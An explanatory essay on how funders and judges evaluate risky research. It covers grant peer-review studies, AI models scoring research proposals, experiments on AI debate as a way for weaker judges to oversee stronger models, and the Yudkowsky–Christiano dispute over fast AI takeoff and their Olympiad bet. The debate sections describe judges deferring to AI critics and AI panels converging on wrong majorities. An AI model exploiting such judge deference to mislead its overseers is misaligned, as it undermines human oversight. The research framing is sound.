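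In the experiments, though, small changes in scores altered the rankings. In 160 reviews, the invented range happened to contain the average of the other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 40 of these and raised them in 14. When Lane and colleagues ranked the proposals on these reviews alone, the changes pushed out four of the top ten in one competition and two of the top five in the other. Each proposal had only about two such reviews, so almost any change would have reshuffled the winners. The turnover is therefore better evidence that rankings are fragile than that bold proposals lost. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the projects were or track their outcomes.

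### Hearing a summary of the risks

Sharing scores differs from debate because the evaluators saw numbers without reasons, and nobody answered on the proposal's behalf. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, put reviewers in a position closer to that of a judge who hears a case. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to imagine a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where a colleague summarizes a proposal that the others cannot read or discuss. Everyone scored one summary that mentioned no weaknesses and a second that described risks in the methods, in the lead scientist's background, or in both.

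Gallo and Schmaling found that risks predicted the scores more strongly than strengths did. The reviewers' own appetite for risk, estimated from a personality test, made no difference.

These results do not show that the reviewers gave risk too much weight. The summaries differed in their risks, but they all described a critical clinical need and the same degree of innovation. A proposal with more risk and the same potential benefit should get a lower score. If L's chance of a promising sign falls from 10% to 5%, its value falls from 3.5 to 1.25. To find out whether reviewers are too cautious, an experimenter would have to show them proposals with both larger risks and larger potential benefits.

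### How novelty affected a proposal's rank

Reviewers may also mark down an unusual idea that nobody has criticized. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) studied the first stage of a $1 million grant program on a hormone-related disease. Applicants described a research idea in several pages, without the preliminary data that funders often want. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals, drawn at random, for likely impact on a scale from 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 scores in total. All names were again hidden.

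Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 22 million medical publications. A librarian trained in the system chose each proposal's keywords, about 12 on average, from the fixed list that librarians use to label medical papers. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so if 13 of those were new, the proposal's novelty would be about 0.20. The actual values ran from 0 to 0.47.

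Evaluators gave lower scores to more novel proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty (0.11) was associated with a score 0.24 points lower. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that a single proposal losing that much would fall by an average of 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points. That drop is modest for a proposal in the middle of the list, but only 12 proposals won prizes, so it could decide the outcome for one near the cutoff.

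Doubts about whether the ideas would work explain only a minority of this penalty, since controlling for the evaluators' feasibility ratings reduced it by 23%. Even if feasibility had explained all of it, the evaluators might still have been wrong, because a less feasible proposal can be more valuable, as L is compared with S.

The researchers assigned evaluators at random but could not do the same with novelty, so the novel proposals may have been worse in some other way. For applicants from the host university, Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for 27 measures of their publication records and for the length of the proposal, and the novelty penalty hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the penalty arose because weaker scientists submitted the novel proposals, but publication records would not show whether a good scientist had submitted a bad idea.

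The published version of the study, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), reports that scores at first rose with novelty and that the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. A single figure for each standard deviation does not show this pattern. Boudreau and colleagues believe that experts misjudge ideas beyond existing knowledge, but they could not rule out that very novel work has worse prospects on average. They cite Lee Fleming's earlier research on patents, which found that new combinations of technologies succeed less often than familiar ones but produce more of the breakthroughs. L has a similar profile, and a funder who can stop after the pilot has less reason to mark it down.

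Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators were harsher on proposals closer to their own research. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Closer experts probably notice more problems, which gives other reviewers some reason to take criticism seriously. But a funder who seeks out the best-informed judges for a long-shot proposal may also get the lowest scores.

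Novelty in this sense also differs from a distant payoff. Testing an old drug on a disease it has never been tried on could produce a new pair of keywords and give an answer within a year, while a thirty-year study of a common treatment might contain no new pairs. The measure can also miss radical ideas. When Marshall and Warren proposed that bacteria cause ulcers, the pair would have counted as familiar if any earlier paper had been indexed under both terms, even one that dismissed the connection. None of these experiments compared early payoffs with late ones, so they offer no direct evidence on how reviewers treat delay.

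### Scientists who preferred divided panels

The NIH mostly ranks proposals by their average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would do the same. They showed 313 scientists who had won NIH grants sets of four real project summaries, each with thirty invented reviewer scores, and asked them to rank the four for funding. The average score mattered most, but between projects with the same average, the scientists tended to prefer the one on which reviewers disagreed more.

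The scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance, a standard measure of spread. For example, they would prefer a project with an average of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5 to one with an average of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3, because the extra variance would make up for an average about 0.7 points lower, and the gap is only 0.2. Scientists who worked closer to a project's subject had a stronger preference for disagreement among reviewers. Carson and colleagues estimated that using these closer experts' preferences would change about 10% of funding decisions, and using those of the whole sample would change about 5%.

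Low and high scores counted about equally in the choice experiment, whereas Lane and colleagues had found that low scores counted for more. Replacing a middling 5 with the worst possible score reduced a project's chances by about as much as replacing it with the best possible score improved them. The different designs may explain this. Lane's evaluators had already given a score when they learned that others disagreed, which gave them a reason to look for what they had missed. The scientists in the choice experiment had no score of their own to reconsider, and saw all thirty at once. They were also not awarding real money, and only 9.2% of those invited to the project's two surveys completed one.

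The running example shows that disagreement among reviewers is a good reason to investigate L further, but not to fund it straight away. Suppose all the reviewers put L's chance of a promising sign at 4%, which makes L worth 0.8, the same as S. If half of them say 8% and half say 0%, the average is still 4%, and L is still worth 0.8 to a funder who has to decide at once. But if a cheap check could first show which half was right, the funder could back L when the answer was 8%, for a value of 2.6, and S otherwise. The funder would then get 1.7 on average instead of 0.8, so the check would be worth up to 0.9. If every reviewer had said 4%, it would be worth nothing.

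Rewarding disagreement might not help the most novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about familiar ones, and scored the novel ones lower.

In a second survey, Carson and colleagues asked another 250 scientists to choose four projects out of ten, and then to drop one because the budget had shrunk. The scientists tended to drop a project that reviewers had disagreed about. When the budget grew instead, they showed no preference for adding such a project. If funders behave the same way, those who cut a long shot when budgets shrink will not necessarily restore it when budgets grow.

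### Risk and novelty in grant renewals

Real funding decisions provide a different kind of evidence. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 periods of funding under the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015, and asked which grants won another period. They measured risk in four ways:

- results that were unusually extreme, whether good or bad
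- papers that disrupted earlier work instead of building on it
- a change of direction from the scientist's previous research
- topics unlike those of others in the field.

On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants was renewed less often than the safest tenth, by 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points. About 45% of all grants were renewed. The penalty was larger for scientists on their first such grant, whose records gave reviewers less information.

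Novelty had the opposite effect in Azoulay and Greenblatt's study, where more novel grants were renewed more often. Their keyword measure was much like the one in the medical school experiment, but they applied it to papers that the grants had already produced, while the medical school's evaluators were judging ideas with no results. This difference in timing may explain why the findings differ. Reviewers may be wary of a new combination until they can see that it has produced results. If so, novelty is a disadvantage mainly before there is any checkable evidence.

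A lower renewal rate for risky grants is not necessarily a mistake. A funder who managed projects like L perfectly would continue only the one in ten that showed the promising sign. An overcautious funder would also stop some of the projects that showed it. If the funder stopped more than 60% of those, L would be worth less than S from the outset, even with a 10% chance of a sign. Renewal rates alone are not enough to distinguish good management from excessive caution, and Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim that risk taking caused the lower rates. Some of the scientists may never have applied for renewal.

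Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs of excessive caution by checking the outcomes of renewed grants. If reviewers held risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they renewed should have done better than the safe ones. Patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often on all four measures, but for the measure based on extreme results, the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for the grant's earlier productivity.

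This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the NIH should have renewed more risky grants. Patents measure commercial uses better than they measure scientific understanding. A few very successful grants could also raise the average for risky grants even if the weakest ones renewed were already poor investments. Whether the NIH should have renewed more depends on how the next risky grants in line would have done, and those were never renewed.

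### Scoring value and likelihood separately

Reviewers usually combine a project's potential value and its chance of success in a single overall score, which makes it hard to tell whether they are being too cautious. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment that separates the two. Three reviewers of each proposal use the funder's standard form. A fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes and rates the value of each from 0 to 10 and its likelihood from 0 to 100%, then fills in the standard form. Multiplying each value by its likelihood and adding the products gives a score to compare with the reviewers' overall verdicts. The plan was for 532 reviews of 133 proposals. The registration was written before the trial finished, so it contains no results. The fourth reviewer is whoever joins last, rather than someone chosen at random, and late reviewers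 may differ from early ones.

On such a form, a reviewer might rate L's prize of 100 a 10, which at a 5% chance gives a score of 0.5. On the same scale, S's return of 2 should rate 0.2, which at a 90% chance gives 0.18, so L scores higher. But a reviewer who feels that any worthwhile project deserves at least a 1 will rate S a 1, for a score of 0.9, and S will score higher. The form also leaves out costs, which for L depend on whether the funder is willing to stop after a failed pilot.

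## AI models as judges of research proposals and debates

A laboratory can also have an AI model screen its proposals, and can change the model's default verdict by rewriting a line of the instructions. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a change. In the study, 12 models judged whether each of 1,099 machine-learning proposals could properly test its hypothesis.

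The proposals came from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI model extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and left out the results. Ho and colleagues counted a proposal as sound if the conference's reviewers gave the paper an average soundness score of 3 or more, and as weak if the average was 2 or less. They dropped papers with scores in between and papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. That left 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

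The ordinary instructions asked for a structured assessment. The strict instructions told the model to call a proposal weak unless the idea and the experimental design were clearly strong and well justified. The table shows the share of proposals that the models judged sound, with the average for all 12 models and the figures for six of them.

| Model | Weak passed, ordinary | Sound passed, ordinary | Weak passed, strict | Sound passed, strict |
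|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary instructions, the average model passed sound proposals 17.8 percentage points more often than weak ones. With strict instructions, the difference was 16.3 points. The strict instructions made the average model reject far more proposals of both kinds, but hardly changed how well it distinguished sound proposals from weak ones.

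The models responded very differently when Ho and colleagues told them to be strict. GPT-5.4 was the best at separating sound proposals from weak ones under the ordinary instructions, but it was useless under the strict ones because it rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got better at telling the two apart under the strict instructions. Kimi Linear passed slightly more of the weak proposals than the sound ones under both sets of instructions. A laboratory that rewrote its instructions without testing them on its own model would have little idea how the change affected the model's judgments.

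The ordinary results also count against the idea that judges always favor the skeptic. Nearly all the models approved too many proposals when nobody had argued against them and there was no penalty for approving them. An AI judge with this tendency may need a skeptic more than a grant panel does.

Whether the ordinary or the strict instructions are the better default depends on the share of proposals that are sound. In the earlier example, 100 proposals all look like the long shot L, but only 30 are sound. Funding a sound one instead of the steady project S gains 2.7 on average, and funding a hopeless one loses 1.8. Suppose an AI judge passes proposals at the average rates in the table, and the funder pays for every pilot that passes. Under the ordinary instructions, the funder backs about 28 sound proposals and 52 hopeless ones, and ends up 19 worse off than if it had funded projects like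 S. Under the strict instructions, it backs 11 sound proposals and 14 hopeless ones, and ends up 4 better off. If half of the 100 proposals were sound, the ordinary instructions would gain 57 and the strict ones only 31. The two defaults do equally well when about 39% of the proposals are sound, but a funder can usually only guess at that share.

### Experts who saw only the plan

This example uses the pass rates for a purpose they were not measured for. Ho and colleagues assessed only whether the methods were good enough, leaving out novelty, importance and the chance that the hypothesis was true. A careful pilot study of an unlikely hypothesis should therefore pass their test, as should a careful study of a dull question.

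Another weakness of the labels is that the conference's reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, while the models saw only the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, with one researcher judging each proposal. Measured against the researchers' labels, the models still passed 64.8% of the weak proposals under the ordinary instructions and 15.0% under the strict ones, so the pattern does not depend on the reviewers having seen the results.

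The researchers were much harsher than the reviewers, though. The published percentages imply that they rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers' scores marked as sound, and accepted only 17 of the 208 marked as weak. Good results may have reassured the reviewers about designs that look doubtful on paper. If so, a judge deciding before the results exist will reject many proposals that would have looked sound once the results were in. The reviewers may also have been too lenient, or some of the 12 researchers too harsh. Because only one researcher judged each proposal, the data can't separate these explanations.

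If the reviewers' labels are correct, the researchers passed 58% of the sound proposals and 8% of the weak ones. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 passed a similar share of the sound proposals (56%) but more than three times as many of the weak ones (27%).

The models do notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But an AI system that looks up related papers before scoring a proposal still approved about two thirds of the weak ones, even at the strictest cutoff Ho and colleagues report.

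### Agreement with safety researchers

No answer key exists for whether a project is worth doing, so in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers instead. They collected 93 human-written proposals for an AI safety fellowship, then had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them and write new proposals answering those questions. Ten safety researchers scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed disagreements and revised their scores.

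Two researchers working alone preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers had discussed with a partner and held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit the discussion and the confidence filter together, and the breakdown supports them. Strongly confident judgments agreed 59% of the time before discussion, and agreement across all judgments was only 49% after it.

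For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of them. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, which extends roughly 10 points on either side of 50% because the test is small. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

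The gap between 60% and 77% probably overstates how far the models are behind the researchers, who had talked the proposals over with a partner while the models had not. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done very badly on the remaining 18, where both answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. That looks more like a misreading of the task than poor judgment about research.

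The researchers' disagreements are at least as interesting to a funder of long shots as the models' scores. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the two researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In L's terms, these are disagreements about the chance of a promising sign and the size of the prize. Another 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which a brief discussion can fix.

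The filters that made the labels reliable also removed most of the pairs that people argue about. If one expert gives a proposal a 10% chance and another gives it 3%, it is unlikely to pass a filter for confident, lopsided preferences that other experts share. The original fellowship proposals were for projects of about four months, and the researchers spent around ten minutes on each new proposal, including discussion. A model that scored 77% on this test would have learned to recognize what experienced people quickly agree on. Nobody has run the projects to see whether the preferred ones turn out better.

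### Research tasks with quick results

Models do much better when they can run an experiment and see the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a data-center chip. Scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes, so feedback on whether an idea had worked came quickly.

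Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits, and compared every model with the best human attempt. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

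Claude Opus 5, one of several models tested in both studies, scored near chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers prefer, but on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems it was about as efficient as the best expert, with a multiplier of 1.12. These results don't establish that AI models have good research judgment when results come quickly and poor judgment otherwise, because the studies differ in both task and scoring. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the model acts, sees a result and tries again, and it is scored on its results. In the proposal study, it reads two documents and picks one, and it is scored on agreement with researchers, who may themselves be wrong.

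Jaffe and Sherburn ran a closer test on the same four problems. They hid the scoring method, so the models knew a final score existed but had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both drops would be expected if the models depended on quick, reliable feedback. But with only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts, who might have slowed down just as much, never attempted the harder version.

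In another experiment, which bears more directly on L, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Always predicting no change gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs kept the lowest possible error at about 0.21. The best models have now closed about half of the gap between these two figures. A judge who could forecast results this way would need fewer pilots. However, the models always had at least two earlier results on the same problem, and L's proponent has none.

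The solutions were also fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a major component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the test did not include picking the problem, which a judge of L and S has to do.

### Debates with something to check

Early experiments on AI debate were designed to give the judge something to check. The judge had to answer a question about a text that only the debaters could read. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates without full access to the text failed to help judges in 2022, and that in 2023 debate beat advice from a single AI system when the debaters could consult the hidden text. In the best-known study of this kind, from 2024, Khan and colleagues let debaters support their arguments with quotations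 that a program verified against the text. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and the judges did even better when the debaters were more persuasive. A verified quotation is nearly ideal evidence because the judge can rely on it without trusting the debater who supplied it, but it can settle a question only if the answer is already in the text.

The results were weaker without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues note that in experiments by Kenton and colleagues, also from 2024, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own.

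They also cite 2026 experiments on programming, mathematics and logic problems, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. One model proposed a solution, a second read it and decided whether to agree, and the two could then exchange rebuttals before a weaker model gave a verdict. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the first model.

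On logic puzzles, debate raised the judges' accuracy by about 11 percentage points for both pairs of models tested. In programming, it raised accuracy by 7.6 points for one pair and made no clear difference for two others. In mathematics, it raised accuracy by between 1.5 and 5 points. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and they did not reject more of the right ones.

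The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of this. In programming, the pair that gained most scored 0.69 without a critic, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.85 with the critic's opening message and 0.83 with the rebuttals as well. A good opening message could name an input on which the program would fail, or a square of the puzzle that broke the pattern. The judge could verify either immediately, which left little to discuss in the rebuttals.

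Judges did not always verify the solution, however. Those in the same pair were correct about 88% of the time when the critic was correct, but only 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Even so, the judges seem to have deferred to the critic a good deal, although they were instructed to check the solution themselves.

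Deference like this could undo the benefit of having skeptics screen long shots. In the example with 30 sound and 70 hopeless proposals, the skeptics found a real flaw in half of the hopeless ones, which made the rest worth funding. But if the judge also accepts mistaken objections that eliminate more than about 22% of the sound proposals, fewer than 40% of the survivors are sound, and the funder is better off with S again.

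### Human and AI judges of factual claims

Judges had less to check in Carro and colleagues' own experiment on little-known technologies, in which people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic air travel or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, in three turns each of at most 100 words. Neither had a hidden text to quote from, so the judge mostly had to decide which account was more coherent.

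A second debater seems to have been essential. When participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong answer in the other half, their accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The human judges had more room to improve than the AI judges. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic, whereas most of the commercial AI models, without any special preparation, already answered about 85% or more of the questions correctly. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

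To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a correct or a mistaken belief about each topic. Under these conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, close to the human result. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched, with its accuracy falling from 13.1% to 8.1% when it began with the mistaken belief. An AI model told to believe something may not behave like a person who really believes it, so this is weak evidence about how either would respond to a proponent whose idea they already thought hopeless.

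Groups of judges did best when they voted without conferring. Majority votes among human judges rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, discussion tended to favor the majority, right or wrong. Judges who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A committee that wants to know whether any member sees promise in a proposal that will probably fail should therefore collect members' estimates before the meeting. An AI committee should not consist of copies of one model.

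*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people already had strong opinions. Human judges talked either with two AI advisers on opposite sides or with a single adviser. Debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10% compared with a single adviser. Judges who accepted the mainstream scientific view gained most, up to 15.2% on claims about COVID-19, while those who doubted it gained 4.7%.

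In that study, AI judges that Rahman and colleagues gave a human-like persona were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. This result is hard to reconcile with the losses that Carro and colleagues found in some models, but the two studies used different claims, models and ways of giving judges prior beliefs. Published research bears on most factual claims about vaccines or the climate, so a debater can cite existing studies that a judge with enough time could look up.

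### The missing experiment

In all of these debates, somebody knew the answer before the debate began. Apparently nobody has published an experiment in which AI systems debated which long-term research direction to choose and the judge's decisions were then compared with how the directions turned out. The results so far support using debate to find errors in a proposal when a judge could confirm those errors. They don't show whether debate would help a judge tell a direction with a 10% chance of success from one with a 3% chance.

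A direct test would be expensive. Suppose debate worked as well as in the earlier example and raised the share of pilots that show a promising sign from 3% to 4.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 2,200 pilots that judges chose after a debate and 2,200 that they chose without one. If each pilot cost a million dollars, as L's might, the trial would cost about $4.4 billion.

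Testing debate on old proposals with known outcomes would cost much less, but an AI debater may have read about the outcome during training, which would make a debate about bacteria and ulcers worthless as a test. A better compromise might be to use problems like Jaffe and Sherburn's, where a pilot takes a few hours. Two models could debate which of several unusual experiments to run, and the researchers could then run them all, including the ones the judge rejected. This would show whether debate helps a judge identify unlikely successes, though only among ideas that take a few hours to test.

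## The 2021 dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano over testable predictions

When nobody can check a long-range claim in time, the people arguing about it can look for a nearer question that they would answer differently. Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate, tried this in September 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. They disagreed about whether AI would improve fairly continuously or jump sharply. Yudkowsky was roughly in the proponent's position, defending a claim about a future event that might come with little warning. Christiano, like a skeptic, asked him for predictions that onlookers could check soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published their online conversations later that year.

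### Smooth progress or a sudden jump

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that systems such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained essentially the right technology, and that its impact would grow predictably as companies scaled it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build a general AI, and that when somebody did, it would probably come as a surprise and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. People in the field call these positions soft and hard takeoff.

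Christiano expressed his view as a forecast that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and growth at the time was 3 or 4%. He argued mainly from competition. If one AI system could transform the world, a slightly worse one would be worth a fortune, so somebody would already have built and sold it. Likewise, an AI that could improve itself enormously in a day would come after one that needed a month. He accepted that sudden leaps happen, but mostly in fields where few people have worked, and he expected the field that led to powerful AI to be very crowded.

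Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse design can have a far smaller effect. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of our impact. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes fell far short of their first airplane's performance. He also doubted that the economy would give much warning, because regulation and institutional inertia would keep weaker AI systems out of industries such as housing and medicine. He also thought the decisive system might come from an unfashionable area of research where nobody else had spent much money.

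The speed of AI takeoff affects which safety research is worth doing. If it is gradual, as Christiano expected, researchers can learn how AI systems go wrong by experimenting on weaker ones, and correct their methods as the systems improve. If Yudkowsky is right that it will be fast, those experiments may miss the problems that matter most, and theoretical work that nobody can test today becomes more valuable. Christiano thought AI would be dangerous at either speed, but he agreed that a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more useful.

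In the running example, suppose the long shot L is theoretical work that is valuable only if there is a jump. A judge who thinks a jump is 30% likely should count L's prize as 30 instead of 100, which makes L worth nothing on average. L would match the steady project S only if the judge thought a jump was 46% likely.

### Christiano's request for predictions

Yudkowsky had claimed that people who reasoned as Christiano did were repeatedly surprised by events. His examples included GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano objected that this was a claim about who predicts better, and that anyone making it should be willing to predict what will happen next. He offered to bet on benchmark scores, revenue from coding assistants, wages, the size of industries or almost anything else Yudkowsky chose.

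Yudkowsky mostly declined to make testable predictions. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days," he wrote. He expected both of them to answer ordinary questions about the next few years by extending existing trends, as any good forecaster would. He thought some trends would break upward, but he couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015. He also saw no use in betting on the jump in AI capabilities itself, since he expected to be dead before he could collect.

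Christiano answered that if their methods agreed about everything before the end, neither of them could claim a better record. Yudkowsky had appealed to a record, so it was reasonable to ask him to add to it in public. Refusing to consider his arguments until he made near-term predictions would have been less reasonable, because a theory can correctly predict where a process ends without predicting much about the path.

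Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear reactor. The chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but at 1.001 times it grows until something stops it. Someone who watched only the power output would see almost nothing before the ratio crossed the threshold of 1.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. They counted neutrons as they stacked the layers of the pile, and could work out in advance which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. Below that threshold, each neutron from an outside source leads to about 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, where k is the multiplication factor. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Their theory predicted a sudden change, but they could still measure the approach to it. Yudkowsky had no equivalent measurement. When Christiano suggested measuring the speed of AI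 progress, Yudkowsky asked what would even go on the graph's vertical axis.

### What an onlooker can learn from each answer

Under Bayes' rule, someone watching the dispute should multiply their odds between the two views by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one view gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. If both views gave the same probability to everything that happens before the predicted jump, the ratio is 1, so those events shouldn't change the odds. An onlooker who in 2021 had good reasons to expect a jump therefore shouldn't have dropped them because 2022 was uneventful. A refusal to bet is evidence against a theory only if a true theory of that kind would have produced something to bet on.

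Yudkowsky's view allowed for more surprises than Christiano's. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance each year to a startling leap in some well-funded part of AI, and Christiano gave it 5%. One leap would multiply the odds by 4 in favor of Yudkowsky's view. A year without one would multiply them by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, in favor of Christiano's, and five such years by about 2.4. Christiano made roughly this complaint during the conversations, that someone who says anything could happen should be a little surprised whenever something boring does. But without Yudkowsky's actual numbers, onlookers couldn't work out how much credit he should lose for uneventful years.

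Yudkowsky had difficulty naming the trend that would break, so Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who took part in the conversations, suggested that the two sides pick a basket of AI benchmarks and bet on how many would rise above trend within two or three years. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks, and one side gives each a 20% chance of breaking upward while the other gives each 10%. If five break, the odds shift by a factor of 5.5 toward the first side. If only one does, they shift by a factor of 4.7 toward the second. An onlooker would learn something in either case, but the actual shifts would be smaller because benchmarks tend to rise together rather than independently. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle what counted as a break, and the idea went no further.

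### The terms of the Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found a testable question in November 2021, while discussing their conversations with readers online. One reader mentioned that the forecast on Metaculus was about an 8% chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students with six problems, and a gold medal usually takes five correct solutions, sometimes four. Yudkowsky thought 8% was too low and answered, "My probability is at least 16%". Christiano first said 4%, then looked through ten years of problems and found that a machine could skip the hardest ones and still win gold more often than he had remembered.

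Christiano set out the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. His revised wording was "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold' instead of 'solves hardest problem.'"

| Result for an AI at the 2022–2025 Olympiads | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | 8% | 16% |
| Solves the hardest problem | 4% | no figure |
| Bronze or silver medal | about 20% | no figure |

Even this left some ambiguity. Yudkowsky had given a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the 2025 contest. Christiano discussed the difference on the Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He also decided to treat "at least 16%" as exactly 16%.

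In July 2024, Google DeepMind's system scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, exactly enough for gold, within the contest's time limits. This satisfied both versions of the deadline, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

His less noticed prediction about the hardest problem held up, partly because of how he had defined "hardest". He counted number 6 as the hardest unless number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra, in which case he counted number 3. In 2024, DeepMind's system solved number 6, which only five human contestants managed. But number 6 was algebra that year and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. In 2025, number 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's system solved it.

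### How much the gold medals should count

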